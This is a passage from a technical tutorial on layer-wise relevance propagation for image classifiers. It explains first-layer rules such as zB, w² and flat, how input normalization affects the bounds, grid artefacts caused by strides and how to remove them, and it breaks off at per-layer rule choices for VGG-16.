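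Most image classifiers normalize their input by subtracting a mean from every pixel and dividing by a standard deviation. For the red channel of ImageNet networks, these are usually 0.485 and 0.229. Black then becomes about −2.12, white becomes 2.25, and a medium grey becomes zero, so the blank areas of the heatmap move to the mid-tones and darker pixels have negative values. Two normalized pixels of −1 and 1.5, each with a weight of 2, contribute −2 and 3, a total of 1. If LRP-z+ as written for ReLU networks divides one unit of relevance between them, they receive −2 and 3, although the rule is meant to avoid negative relevance.

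Normalization also changes the result of LRP-0. If the example neuron receives normalized pixels, it needs weights of (0.458, −0.229) and a bias of 0.485 to compute the same sum for the same image. LRP-0 without the bias then assigns the pixels relevances of (0.90, 0.70) instead of (1.6, 0).

### Three rules for pixels

In *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition*, Montavon, Bach and colleagues (2015) derived two better rules from the root search described earlier. The search starts from the actual pixels and changes them in some direction v until the neuron's output reaches zero. Pixel i's share of neuron j's relevance is then proportional to v_i w_ij, where w_ij is the weight between them, so the choice of direction determines the rule.

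The zB rule is for pixels with a lowest value l and a highest value h. It searches for a root, an input at which the neuron's sum is zero, by moving each pixel towards l if its weight is positive and towards h if its weight is negative, which lowers the sum most. The w² rule is for inputs without limits and takes the shortest path to a root, which runs along the weight vector. The flat rule does not search for a root. It divides relevance equally among the n values in the neuron's receptive field, the part of the image that can affect it.

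    zB      R_i = Σ_j  R_j · (x_i w_ij − l_i w⁺_ij − h_i w⁻_ij)
                             / Σ_m (x_m w_mj − l_m w⁺_mj − h_m w⁻_mj)

    w²      R_i = Σ_j  R_j · w_ij² / Σ_m w_mj²

    flat    R_i = Σ_j  R_j / n

For the example neuron, the zB rule moves the pixels from (0.8, 0) towards (0, 1). Along this path the sum falls from 1.6 to −1, reaching zero 62 percent of the way, at (0.31, 0.62). At that point the first pixel has fallen by 0.49 and has a weight of 2, so its relevance is 0.98. The second has risen by 0.62 and has a weight of −1, so its relevance is 0.62.

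| Rule | Root point | Shares | What the answer claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | (0, 0) | 1.6, 0 | Compared with a black image, only the first pixel adds anything |
| zB | (0.31, 0.62) | 0.98, 0.62 | The first pixel helped by being bright, the second by being dark |
| w² | (0.16, 0.32) | 1.28, 0.32 | The neuron is more sensitive to the first pixel, whatever the two values are |
| Flat | none needed | 0.8, 0.8 | The evidence is somewhere in these two pixels |

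All four answers add up to 1.6, so conservation cannot decide between them.

The root point of the w² rule is a possible image here, but for pixels of (0.8, 1) it would be (0.56, 1.12), which includes a pixel brighter than white. The zB rule avoids such points but has a bias of its own. It gives each pixel a share proportional to how far the sum would fall if that pixel alone changed to the value that minimises the sum, so every pixel not already at that value receives positive relevance. A grey pixel of 0.5 with a weight of −1 lowers the sum by 0.5 compared with a black one, yet the zB rule gives it positive relevance because a white pixel would lower the sum further. The first layer therefore cannot show opposing evidence.

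Montavon and colleagues compared the w² and zB rules on pairs of MNIST digits. A network with 400 hidden neurons had to detect a target digit from 0 to 3 next to a distracting digit from 4 to 9. Both rules assigned most of the relevance to the target digit, conserved total relevance and gave no pixel negative relevance. Both sets of heatmaps were blurred, but the zB heatmaps were complete and well aligned with the strokes, while the w² heatmaps were slightly misaligned. When they tried LRP-ε and LRP-αβ in every layer, some settings gave negative relevance to the black areas, where the pixel value was −0.5 rather than zero, but they found those heatmaps sharper than the ones from deep Taylor decomposition. They judged alignment and sharpness by eye.

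### Normalizing the bounds

The commonest mistake with the zB rule is to normalize the image and leave the bounds at 0 and 1. The bounds need the same treatment as the pixels, separately for each colour channel:

    mean = torch.tensor([0.485, 0.456, 0.406]).view(1, 3, 1, 1)
    std  = torch.tensor([0.229, 0.224, 0.225]).view(1, 3, 1, 1)
    low  = ((0 - mean) / std).expand_as(x)
    high = ((1 - mean) / std).expand_as(x)

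    def zB(conv, x, R, low, high):
        x, l, h = [t.detach().clone().requires_grad_() for t in (x, low, high)]
        w = conv.weight.detach()
        f = lambda t, w: F.conv2d(t, w, None, conv.stride, conv.padding)
        z = f(x, w) - f(l, w.clamp(min=0)) - f(h, w.clamp(max=0))
        s = (R / (z + 1e-9)).detach()
        (z * s).sum().backward()
        return (x * x.grad + l * l.grad + h * h.grad).detach()

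The zB rule gives the same result on either scale if the bounds are normalized too. Normalization divides the distance between a pixel and its bound by the standard deviation, and the equivalent weight is the original weight multiplied by the standard deviation, so the product doesn't change. The normalized version of the example neuron again gets (0.98, 0.62), as long as the rule leaves out the bias.

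With bounds of 0 and 1, the rule assigns relevances of (0.75, 0.85), and the dark pixel now appears more important than the bright one. Darkening the first pixel from 0.8 to 0.3 makes the error worse. The neuron's sum and relevance fall to 0.6, and the correct shares are 0.23 and 0.38. The wrong bounds give −0.65 and 1.25, so the first pixel receives negative relevance even though it supported the neuron.

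Montavon and colleagues prove that the shares are never negative as long as every pixel lies between its bounds. With bounds of 0 and 1, pixels darker than the mean of 0.485 get negative shares where the weight is positive, and pixels brighter than 0.714 get them where the weight is negative. Shadows and highlights should therefore tend to fill with positive and negative dots in the pattern of the filters, while the tones in between look normal. This pattern is easy to mistake for the speckle that noisy first-layer filters cause.

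Passing an array of positive relevances through the first layer alone can reveal wrong bounds. Any clearly negative pixel in the result means that some input values lie outside the bounds. Layer totals don't reveal this, because the shares add up to the neuron's relevance with any bounds. Noise added to an image for a stability test can also push values outside correct bounds, in which case clipping the noisy image to the valid range helps.

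Bounds that are too wide cause a different fault. With bounds of 0 and 255 for pixels between 0 and 1, the example neuron's shares are 0.01 and 1.59. Nearly all the relevance goes to pixels with negative weights, and the pixel values hardly affect the result. The fault is easy to miss because neither share is negative.

In their later tutorial, Montavon and colleagues estimate that the zB rule takes about seven times as much computation as a forward pass, compared with three times for LRP-z+. Since only one layer uses the zB rule, the total computation for a heatmap increases much less.

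### What the w² and flat rules leave out

The w² and flat rules do not use the pixel values, so the image affects the heatmap only through the relevance that reaches the first layer's neurons. Two images that produce the same relevances there have identical heatmaps.

Some of the fine detail in a w² heatmap comes from the shape of the filters. For example, a filter with weights (−1, 0, 1) responds to a vertical edge. The w² rule distributes one unit of relevance across its three pixels as (0.5, 0, 0.5), which appears as two lines with a gap between them. The gap comes from the filter's zero weight, regardless of the middle pixel's value. The flat rule assigns a third to each pixel, which removes the double line but gives relevance to a pixel that doesn't affect the neuron. This error is small if the window is 3 pixels wide and much larger if it is 11.

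The w² rule also depends on the units of the input, which matters for data other than images. Suppose a network receives a joint angle in radians. Switching to degrees multiplies the input by about 57, so an equivalent network has a weight 57 times smaller, and the squared weight shrinks by a factor of about 3,300. The angle's relevance almost disappears although the network computes the same function. Standardizing all inputs to a similar spread before training reduces this problem. Changing units doesn't affect the zB rule if the bounds change units too.

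### Stopping the detailed pass at a higher layer

The flat rule can also be applied to layers above the first. *Controlling Explanatory Heatmap Resolution and Semantics via Decomposition Depth* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2016) proposed choosing a cut-off point in the network. LRP uses activations and weights as usual above that point, while every layer below it distributes relevance evenly, so only the positions and sizes of the receptive fields matter there.

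The choice of layer sets the resolution. In VGG-16, the relevance of a single neuron spreads over the following areas of the 224 by 224 pixel image:

| Highest layer with the flat rule | Area in pixels |
|---|---|
| First convolution | 3 by 3 |
| Last convolution before the second pooling layer | 14 by 14 |
| Last convolution before the third | 40 by 40 |
| Last convolution before the fourth | 92 by 92 |
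| Last convolution before the fifth | 196 by 196 |

If the software applies the flat rule one layer at a time, the centre of each area receives more relevance than the edges because more paths lead to it. In one dimension, for example, two successive windows of width 3 divide a neuron's relevance into shares of 1/9, 2/9, 3/9, 2/9 and 1/9. The pooling layers below the cut-off must also divide relevance equally, or the activations will influence the result again.

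The cut-off changes what the heatmap means as well as how sharp it is. With a high cut-off, the heatmap shows where the network found higher-level features, such as a face, but not which pixels made up the face. With a low cut-off, it shows local cues such as edges. Bach and colleagues illustrated this on photographs from PASCAL VOC 2007, using a convolutional network and a Fisher vector classifier, the older type that recognised horses by a copyright tag. The Fisher vector classifier summarises patches of the image with hand-designed descriptors, so earlier work spread each descriptor's relevance evenly over its patch. Bach and colleagues used the layout of each descriptor, a grid of 4 by 4 cells, to make these heatmaps 16 times finer. For one picture of a chair, only the finer heatmap clearly showed that the classifier relied mostly on the structure of the chair itself.

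They suggest using both resolutions in medicine, with a coarse heatmap to locate malignant tissue in a large image and a fine one to verify the finding. Their evidence consists of example images, so it doesn't show which cut-off is most faithful to a network. A coarse heatmap implies a weaker claim, which is an advantage when the fine detail comes mainly from the filters.

The method fails if there is a dense layer below the cut-off. Every neuron in such a layer takes input from the whole layer below, so dividing relevance equally among its inputs produces a uniform heatmap. Bach and colleagues suggest trying the w² rule here, which at least takes the differences between weights into account.

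### Colour channels and mixed inputs

Adding each pixel's red, green and blue relevances gives a single heatmap, but the addition must keep their signs and come before any rescaling. For example, channel relevances of 5, −4 and 0 add up to 1. Adding their absolute values would give 9 and make the pixel look far more important. A large gap between the two sums is still worth noting, because it means that strong positive and negative relevances cancel in a pixel that looks nearly blank.

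Separate heatmaps for the color channels are easy to misread. Suppose a neuron detects red with weights (1, −1, −1), and a pixel is pure red, (1, 0, 0). LRP-0 gives all the relevance to the red channel. The zB rule with bounds of 0 and 1 gives a third to each channel, because the absence of green and blue is also evidence for red. Someone who saw only the green heatmap might conclude that the network had detected green. With the flat rule, the three heatmaps are always identical.

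Some layers combine pixels with activations from elsewhere in the network. Rieger and colleagues encountered this in a recurrent network, which processes an image in pieces and carries a hidden state from one piece to the next. They computed zB terms for the pixels and LRP-z+ terms for the hidden state, then divided each term by the sum of all the terms. For example, if a black pixel with a weight of −1 has a zB term of 1 and a hidden activation has an LRP-z+ term of 3, the pixel gets a quarter of the relevance. Passing the pixels through their own ReLU layer first makes this combined rule unnecessary.

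### First-layer rules in recent work

Researchers still use both the zB and the w² rule outside ordinary image classification. *Faster ISNet for Background Bias Mitigation on Deep Neural Networks* (Bassi, Decherchi and Cavalli, 2024) builds on ISNet, a classifier that computes LRP heatmaps during training and penalizes relevance in the background. One of its uses is detecting COVID-19 in chest X-rays, where markings outside the lungs can reveal which hospital an image came from. The original ISNet uses the zB rule in the first layer and LRP-ε everywhere else. The choice of first-layer rule matters more here than in a heatmap for display. If black pixels had a value of zero, LRP-ε in the first layer would give them no relevance, so the penalty could not act on them directly. The zB rule is optional in at least one of the faster versions.

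Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used the w² rule in the first layer of all their networks. They studied how reinforcement learning agents come to rely on different objects during training in Atari games, a custom version of Pong and simulations of a human body performing visual tasks. Above the first layer, they used LRP-z+ for the games and LRP-αβ with α = 2 for the simulated body, whose inputs and activations can be negative. They then summed the relevance of each object's pixels, such as those of the ball or the paddle, and averaged the result over 50 inputs.

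Adding up relevance over whole objects makes the fine structure of the w² heatmap less important, but small objects can still lose relevance to their surroundings. Suppose a first-layer filter covers 8 by 8 pixels with weights of similar size, and a ball fills 8 of those 64 pixels. The w² rule gives the ball only about an eighth of the neuron's relevance, even if the neuron responded to nothing else. Comparing a ball with a larger paddle is therefore less reliable than comparing the same ball at different stages of training. Beylier and colleagues mainly compare stages of training and different agents on a fixed set of inputs, and they repeated their main results with gradients and with a method that blurs parts of the image. The zB rule would have been another useful check for the games, where pixel values have known limits.

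## Grid patterns and speckle from strides and first-layer filters

A first-layer rule determines how each neuron divides its relevance among the pixels in its window. A pixel's total also depends on how many windows cover it, and if the stride is greater than 1, that number usually varies between pixels. The heatmap then shows a regular grid that is unrelated to the object in the image. Irregular speckle has other causes, including noisy first-layer filters, and needs a different fix.

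### Counting windows

Suppose a one-dimensional layer has windows of width 3 and a stride of 2. The windows cover pixels 0 to 2, 2 to 4, 4 to 6 and so on, so away from the border every even pixel lies in two windows and every odd pixel in one. If each neuron has a relevance of 1 and divides it equally, as under the flat rule, the pixels receive:

    pixel        1     2     3     4     5
    windows      1     2     1     2     1
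    relevance   1/3   2/3   1/3   2/3   1/3

In two dimensions, the counts for rows and columns multiply. A 3 by 3 filter with stride 2 covers some pixels four times, some twice and some once, in the ratio 4 : 2 : 2 : 1. The same counting works for any layer:

| Filter and stride | Windows per pixel, one dimension | Windows per pixel, two dimensions | Highest to lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3, stride 2 | 2, 1 | 4, 2, 2, 1 | 4 |
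| 7 × 7, stride 2 | 4, 3 | 16, 12, 12, 9 | 1.8 |
| 11 × 11, stride 4 | 3, 3, 3, 2 | 9, 6 or 4 | 2.25 |
| 4 × 4, stride 4 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 × 1, stride 2 | 1, 0 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | – |

ResNets start with 7 by 7 filters and stride 2, and AlexNet, an influential classifier from 2012, starts with 11 by 11 filters and stride 4. In each repeating 4 by 4 tile of AlexNet's input, nine pixels are each covered by nine filter windows, six pixels by six windows, and one pixel by four. All pixels are covered by the same number of windows whenever the stride divides the filter width.

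The last row describes the skip connections of ResNets where the grid shrinks, which use a 1 by 1 convolution of stride 2. Herdt, Schmidt and colleagues (2023) point out in *How GAN Generators can Invert Networks in Real-Time* that this convolution uses only a quarter of its input positions, so the rest get no gradient through it. They get no relevance through it either. The other branch of the block may still supply some, but if it also begins with a 1 by 1 convolution of stride 2, as in the original ResNet-50, those positions have no effect on the output and should get no relevance.

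A heatmap can be uneven even when every pixel lies in the same number of filter windows, because the weights matter too. In *Smooth Deep Saliency*, Herdt, Schmidt and colleagues (2024) give the example of a 2 by 2 filter with weights 1, 1, 1 and −1 and a stride of 2. Each pixel lies in exactly one window, but one pixel in each window has a gradient of −1 and the other three have 1.

With a filter of width 3 and stride 2, even pixels receive gradient through the first and third weights, and odd pixels through the second. The gradient is therefore uniform only if the second weight equals the sum of the other two, as in (1, 2, 1). Kinoshita and Kiya (2020), in *Fixed Smooth Convolutional Layer for Avoiding Checkerboard Artifacts in CNNs*, state that, in general, the filter must be the convolution of a block of equal weights, as wide as the stride, with some other filter. For example, (1, 2,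 1) is (1, 1) convolved with (1, 1). They consider it impractical to rely on training to satisfy this condition exactly.

Strides in deeper layers produce coarser grids, because the grid spacing in pixels is the product of all strides up to and including that layer. ResNet-50 can therefore produce grids with spacings of 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 pixels.

A grid in the heatmap can reflect real differences in sensitivity. A pixel in four windows can influence four neurons per filter, while a pixel in one window can influence only one, so the network may be more sensitive to the first. But this depends on how the image lines up with the windows, and shifting the image by one pixel would change that alignment. The grid is therefore useful for predicting what happens when a single pixel changes, but not for identifying which part of a dog the network recognised.

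### Noisy filters

Montavon and colleagues associate noisy first-layer filters with classifiers that are "not optimally trained or structured". In a well-trained image classifier, these filters usually look like smooth edges, stripes and patches of colour. In a poorly trained classifier, neighbouring weights can differ almost at random, and the propagation rule copies these differences into the heatmap.

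Suppose a filter has the weights (2, −0.5, 1.5). The w² rule divides one unit of relevance into shares of 0.62, 0.04 and 0.35. If only one neuron in the neighbourhood has any relevance, the first pixel receives sixteen times as much as the pixel next to it.

With a stride of 1, overlapping windows can hide this noise. If all neighbouring neurons have a relevance of 1, every pixel receives each of the three shares once, which adds up to 1 everywhere. In practice, only some neurons fire and their relevances differ, so part of the noise remains as speckle. With a stride of 2, equal relevances no longer help: even pixels receive 0.96 and odd pixels 0.04. A large stride can therefore turn noise in the filters into a strong grid. (A real first layer has dozens of filters, and their noise partly averages out.)

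### Telling a grid from speckle

The simplest check is to plot the first-layer filters as small colour images. If many of them look like random dots, longer training or stronger regularization may help, though either would produce a new network with new heatmaps. Another check is to apply the flat rule, which ignores the weights, in the first layer only. Any speckle that remains probably comes from higher layers, for instance from max-pooling or a rule close to the gradient.

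To test for a grid with spacing d, one can average the relevance of all pixels that have the same position within a d by d tile:

    H, W = R.shape
    R = R[:H - H % d, :W - W % d]
    tile = R.reshape(H // d, d, W // d, d).mean(axis=(0, 2))

A heatmap without a grid gives nearly equal values. If the values for d = 2 are close to the ratio 16 : 12 : 12 : 9, a first layer with 7 by 7 filters and stride 2 is the likely source. Averaging the heatmaps of a few hundred images first helps, because the grid stays in the same place relative to the frame while the objects and most of the speckle average out. If positive and negative relevances cancel, the test should also be run on absolute values.

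The heatmap's Fourier spectrum also distinguishes grid patterns from speckle. A grid with a spacing of d pixels produces isolated peaks at multiples of 1/d cycles per pixel, which means 1/2 for a stride of 2, and 1/4 and 1/2 for a stride of 4. Speckle instead raises the power over a broad range of high frequencies.

Blocks 32 pixels wide may simply come from enlarging a coarse heatmap. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026) examines such blocks in class activation maps, which compute relevance on the network's last feature map and then enlarge the result. Three vision networks with a 7 by 7 final grid all showed the blocks after enlargement to 224 by 224 pixels. Only one of the three, Swin-B, divides the image into shifted windows, so these windows can't be the cause. An LRP heatmap that stops at a 7 by 7 layer and is then enlarged would have the same blocks, and changing the backward pass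 through the strides would not remove them.

### Averaging over shifted copies

A grid stays fixed to the frame when the image moves, which suggests a repair that needs no access to the network's layers. Shift averaging explains several slightly shifted copies of the image, moves each heatmap back into place and takes the mean. Montavon and colleagues write it as

    R*(x) = (1/|T|) Σ_τ τ⁻¹( R(τ(x)) )

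where T is the set of shifts, τ shifts the image and τ⁻¹ shifts the heatmap back. In PyTorch:

    def shift_average(explain, x, d):
        total = 0
        for i in range(d):
            for j in range(d):
                R = explain(torch.roll(x, (i, j), dims=(-2, -1)))
                total = total + torch.roll(R, (-i, -j), dims=(-2, -1))
        return total / d**2

The function `explain` must use the same class for every copy. `torch.roll` wraps pixels that leave one side of the image around to the opposite side, so cropping the original photograph at slightly different positions is better if it is larger than the network's input.

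In the one-dimensional example, the unshifted image gives even pixels 2/3 and odd pixels 1/3. Shifting the image by one pixel and realigning the result swaps these values. Averaging the two results gives every pixel 1/2, which removes the grid.

The shifts have to span the full stride. With windows of width 11 and stride 4, the number of windows covering each pixel along one axis repeats as 3, 3, 3 and 2. Averaging over shifts of 0 and 1 still leaves values of 3, 3, 2.5 and 2.5, whereas shifts of 0, 1, 2 and 3 give every pixel 2.75. Using all four shifts in both dimensions takes 16 heatmaps. Completely removing a grid with a spacing of 32 pixels would take 1,024 heatmaps, with shifts of up to 31 pixels, so the method is practical only for fine grids.

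The number of shifts along each axis should also be a multiple of the stride. With stride 2, five shifts from −2 to 2 put an even pixel at an even position three times and at an odd position twice. For a filter of width 3, this gives averages of 8/15 and 7/15, which leaves a faint grid. Two shifts would remove the grid entirely.

### Evidence for shift averaging and its limits

Montavon and colleagues demonstrated shift averaging on MNIST, using a dense network and LRP-αβ with α = 2. Averaging over 5 by 5 shifts, up to two pixels in each direction, made the noisy original heatmaps much cleaner, and more shifts reduced the noise further. A dense network has no strides, so this demonstration supports using shift averaging against noise but doesn't test it on grid patterns.

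For grids, Montavon and colleagues cite a study of faces that used this averaging to reduce the stride artefact of a first convolution. *Identifying individual facial expressions by deconstructing a neural network* (Arbabzadah, Montavon and colleagues, 2016) explained networks that rate photographs for happiness, attractiveness and other attributes, again with α = 2. The paper does not describe the averaging step or compare heatmaps with and without it. Arbabzadah and colleagues tested the heatmaps' content by covering parts of a face with skin colour. Covering the mouth, which the heatmaps had highlighted, clearly lowered the happiness score, but covering the eyes did not.

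Arbabzadah and colleagues noticed straight lines in the heatmaps of two attractive faces and suggested that the lines might indicate symmetry, but a stride can also produce straight lines. Shifting the photograph by one pixel would help distinguish the two explanations, because lines that come from the face should move with it.

According to Montavon and colleagues, using too many shifts causes two problems. The network may receive inputs unlike its training images and respond erratically. Averaging also changes how much evidence each image appears to contain, favouring images whose prediction tolerates shifts. In their demonstration, the heatmap of one handwritten 8 became weaker as they added shifts.

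The second problem follows from conservation. If each heatmap adds up to the logit of its shifted copy, the average heatmap adds up to the average logit. Suppose two images have a logit of 10. Four shifted copies of the first all have a logit of 10, while four shifted copies of the second have logits of 10, 8, 4 and 2. The averaged heatmaps add up to 10 and 6, so the second looks weaker on a shared colour scale. Recording the logit for every shift reveals this. It also shows when the predicted class changes, and such a change is a good reason to use smaller shifts.

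Shift averaging combines several relevance values for the same pixel, whereas blurring the heatmap mixes the values of neighbouring pixels. If a line one pixel wide has a relevance of 3 in every realigned heatmap, it keeps that value in the average. Blurring over three pixels would spread it into three values of 1.

### Alternatives and what they were tested on

Shift averaging with 16 copies takes 16 times as much computation as a single heatmap. Other repairs change the backward pass or the network, but most of the evidence for them comes from methods other than LRP:

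| Repair | Training needed | Tested on | Effect on a grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift averaging | None | LRP-αβ | Removes it if the shifts span the stride |
| Backward pass at stride 1 | None | Guided backpropagation | Reduces it |
| Averaging rolled gradients | None | Gradients, integrated gradients, DeepLIFT | Reduces it for stride 2 |
| Smooth surrogate layers | New layers only | Gradients, integrated gradients, DeepLIFT | Reduces it |
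| Averaging over added noise | None | Gradients and LRP | Little or none |
| Smoothing before downsampling | Whole network | B-cos maps, training gradients | Removes it |

Oramas, Wang and Tuytelaars (2017), in *Visual Explanation by Interpretation*, run the backward pass as if every layer had a stride of 1. This requires a larger array of values from the layer above. For an input of width A, a filter of width M, padding O on each side and stride S, the output widths are

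    actual stride:   B  = (A + 2O − M) / S + 1      (rounded down)
    stride 1:        B′ = A + 2O − M + 1

An 11 by 11 filter with no padding has 54 positions along each side of a 224-pixel input at stride 4, and 214 at stride 1. Oramas and colleagues therefore stretch the array from 54 to 214 values per side by copying the nearest value, then apply the backward step with stride 1.

The grid in the lower layers of their network became visibly weaker. When they covered up to 30 percent of the image, choosing patches according to the heatmap, the change in the network's confidence differed by only 2 percent on average from the change with ordinary guided backpropagation. The smoother maps therefore seem to highlight about as much relevant evidence as the ordinary ones.

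Using this idea with LRP requires two changes. First, copying each value about 16 times multiplies the total relevance by about 16, so the software has to scale the result down. Second, LRP divides by each neuron's sum, and the network never computed sums for the skipped positions, so the software has to run the layer forward once with stride 1. Some of these extra sums may be close to zero or differ in sign from the neuron whose relevance is copied, which makes LRP-z+ a safer choice than LRP-0. This version still needs testing.

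Herdt and colleagues' *Smooth Deep Saliency* offers a simpler change for layers with stride 2. It averages four copies of the gradient at the layer's input, shifted by (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1) positions. On the one-dimensional pattern of 2/3 and 1/3, the same operation gives 1/2 everywhere. It would also conserve relevance in LRP, because shifting values doesn't change their sum. Unlike shift averaging, it blurs the heatmap slightly, because it combines neighbouring positions within one map.

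They also replaced strided convolutions with surrogate layers trained to reproduce the original layers' outputs. Each surrogate consists of a 3 by 3 convolution, bilinear downsampling and another 3 by 3 convolution. A third method averages four shifted copies in the forward pass as well, which changes the predictions. A ResNet34's ImageNet accuracy was 73.3 percent originally, 73.1 percent with surrogates and 53.3 percent with the changed forward pass.

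The table below shows the changes in the DeepLIFT maps relative to those of the original networks. Total variation, which measures the differences between neighbouring values, covers four networks. The other two columns cover only the three ImageNet networks.

| Method | Total variation (lower is smoother) | Insertion score (higher is better) | Deletion score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
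| Surrogate layers | −10.5% | +2.1% | +11.8% |
| Changed backward pass | −13.9% | +0.8% | +16.2% |
| Changed forward pass | −17.2% | −7.0% | +44.2% |

All three methods made the maps smoother but worsened the deletion scores. Herdt and colleagues suggest that the original network does rely on some positions more than others because of its strides, so removing the grid makes the map less accurate about which positions to delete. They recommend trying the changed backward pass first because it needs no training.

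These results apply to maps computed in hidden layers. Herdt and colleagues left the first strided convolution unchanged, and the ResNet34 maps at the input showed no strong checkerboard even without the repair. This may be partly because the windows of ResNet34's 7 by 7 first layer cover each pixel a fairly similar number of times. For pixel-level LRP heatmaps, a practitioner would have to apply the repair to the first layer too and check the result with pixel-flipping.

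### Averaging over noise

SmoothLRP, introduced in 2021, averages LRP heatmaps over noisy copies of the image, as SmoothGrad does with gradients. This can reduce speckle that comes from a gradient that changes sharply between similar inputs. It should do little against a grid, because pixel noise doesn't move the windows. Under the flat rule, the ratio of 2/3 to 1/3 stays the same in every copy as long as the neurons' relevances stay equal. Noise in the filters is also the same in every copy.

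*NoiseGrad* (2021) addresses the filters more directly by adding noise to the network's weights. It used LRP-γ among its explanation methods and found that noise in the weights, alone or together with noise in the image, did better than SmoothGrad on most quality measures for a ResNet-18. However, the resulting heatmap explains an average over many slightly different networks. *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame* (2019) smooths the activation functions instead, which also made LRP heatmaps smoother and harder to manipulate. Neither approach changes the number of windows that cover a pixel.

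How many noisy copies are enough? Binder, Takmil-Homayouni and Dogan (2025), in *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions*, prove that the error falls in proportion to 1/√m for m independent copies, so halving it takes four times as many. If a pixel's relevance always lies within a range of width r, the average is within t of its long-run value with probability 1 − δ when

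    m ≥ r² · ln(2/δ) / (2t²)

For LRP-z+ with a total relevance of 1, the limit r is 1 whatever the size of the network's weights, so an error of at most 0.1 with 95 percent probability requires 185 copies. The corresponding limits for gradients and LRP-ε depend on the weights.

This guarantee is too loose for choosing m in practice. A 224 by 224 image has 50,176 pixels, so an error of 0.1 is about 5,000 times the average relevance of a pixel. For LRP-αβ with α = 2 and ten layers, the limit on r is 786,432, which makes the formula useless. Adding copies until the heatmap stops changing visibly is more practical. The theorem also covers only independent random changes, such as noise or altered colours. Shift averaging uses each shift once, so its effect on a grid follows from the window counts instead.

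### Retraining with less aliasing

Retraining with a smaller first-layer stride can reduce or remove the cause of the grid. With 11 by 11 filters, reducing the stride from 4 to 2 lowers the ratio between the highest and lowest window counts from 2.25 to 1.44, and a stride of 1 makes all counts equal away from the border. This requires much more computation, because halving the stride gives the following layers four times as many positions to process.

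Another option, which takes less computation, is to smooth the activations before reducing their number. Kinoshita and Kiya insert a fixed layer that averages 2 by 2 positions before each convolution with stride 2. In one dimension, the relevances of 2/3 and 1/3 then pass down through an averaging window of width 2, so each position receives half of each and the grid disappears. They confirmed that the pattern vanished from the gradient of a small network, but did not look at heatmaps. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 also rose, from 81.2 to 86.2 percent for a ResNet-18 and from 85.2 to 86.3 percent for a ResNet-101. They trained without data augmentation, so the gain may be smaller in a normal training run.

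Arya, Agnihotri and colleagues (2025), in *Faithful, Interpretable Chest X-ray Diagnosis with Artifact-free B-cos Networks*, did examine heatmaps, and they explain the grid as aliasing. Keeping every d-th position of a feature map adds shifted copies of its frequency spectrum to the original, and these overlap if the map contains frequencies above 1/(2d) cycles per position. They replaced every stride-2 convolution with a stride-1 convolution and a separate downsampling step. BlurPool blurs the map before downsampling, while ASAP cuts off the high frequencies in the Fourier domain. They then fine-tuned the networks on chest X-rays.

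The grid disappeared from the example heatmaps. For a ResNet-50 that detects pneumonia, the overlap between the heatmaps and the radiologists' boxes rose from 4.7 percent to about 10 percent, but the share of positive evidence inside the boxes fell from 24 percent to 20 or 21 percent. Accuracy also fell, from 80.5 percent to between 79 and 80 percent. On a larger network, ConvNeXt-base, the share of positive evidence inside the boxes rose from 19 percent to between 20 and 22 percent. The evidence is therefore weaker for better localization than for a cleaner appearance. The heatmaps came from B-cos networks, which produce their own explanations, so the size of the benefit for LRP is unknown.

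### Images larger than the network's input

Medical scans and street scenes are often much larger than the images a network was trained on. Montavon and colleagues suggest moving the network across the large image X and explaining the sum of its scores:

    g(X) = Σ_s f(X[s])

Here X[s] is the patch at location s. Each patch gets its own heatmap, and a pixel's total relevance is the sum of its relevance in all the patches that contain it. Applied this way, a network trained on the small CIFAR-10 images highlights the pixels relevant to "horse" in a larger picture.

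Overlapping patches produce the same uneven counts as overlapping filters, on a larger scale. With patches of 224 pixels and steps of 150, some strips of the image lie in two patches and others in one, so the heatmap has broad bands. Steps of 112 pixels avoid the bands because 112 divides 224. An image of 1,120 by 1,120 pixels needs 81 patches at this step size. Away from the border, every pixel lies in four patches, but a pixel in the corner lies in only one and looks fainter. Dividing each pixel's relevance by its number of patches corrects this, though the heatmap no longer adds up to g(X).

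A convolutional network can instead process the whole image in one pass if a global pooling layer is added at the top after training. This is faster because overlapping patches share computations. Montavon and colleagues warn that this is not equivalent to the sliding window and can give unreliable heatmaps when the convolutions use border padding. If in doubt, they prefer the sliding window.

Suppose a zero-padded convolution has a filter of width 3 whose weights are all 1, and its input is 1 everywhere. The output is 3 inside a patch but 2 at its edge, where the filter covers one of the added zeros. In a single pass over the large image, the same position is no longer at an edge, so its output is 3. The upper layers learned their weights from patches with these lower edge values and may respond differently without them.

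The effect of padding spreads inward from the edge with every layer. In the last convolutional layer of VGG-16, only the four central positions have a receptive field that fits entirely inside the input, so padding can influence all the others. Comparing the score of one patch with the score that the single-pass network computes for the same region shows how much this matters for a given network.

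Padding can also cause a small loss of relevance at the border of an ordinary heatmap. A 3 by 3 window at the corner of an image covers four real pixels and five added zeros. If the flat rule divides by nine, five ninths of the neuron's relevance lands outside the image. Dividing by the number of real pixels preserves the total relevance. For the w² rule, the denominator should likewise include only the weights that fall on real pixels.

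## Choosing a rule for each layer

Every layer needs a propagation rule, and no single rule works well in all of them. LRP-0 keeps supporting and opposing evidence in proportion, but its noise builds up over many layers. LRP-z+ produces smooth heatmaps, but they are not specific to the class being explained. A composite uses each rule in the layers where its weakness does the least harm.

The usual composite uses LRP-0 or LRP-ε in the dense layers, where the classes mix most and there are too few layers for much noise to build up. It uses LRP-γ or LRP-αβ in the convolutions and a rule made for pixels in the first layer. *Towards Best Practice in Explaining Neural Network Decisions with LRP* (Kohlbrenner, Bauer et al., 2019) describes this as a practice that had spread among researchers because the heatmaps looked better, without anyone measuring the benefit. In one of the paper's examples,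 a photograph of a Bernese mountain dog and a tiger cat, applying LRP-0 or LRP-z+ to all of VGG-16 gave heatmaps that highlighted the same areas for both animals, while the composite separated the two.

### VGG-16 layer by layer

VGG-16 has 13 convolutions, 5 max-pooling layers and 3 dense layers. The table lists them from output to pixels and gives two composites that are good starting points. The middle column follows the code in *Tutorial* (Montavon, 2016), a programming guide to LRP last updated in 2019. The right-hand column is the main configuration that Rao and colleagues used on VGG19, with proportional redistribution added for the pooling layers.

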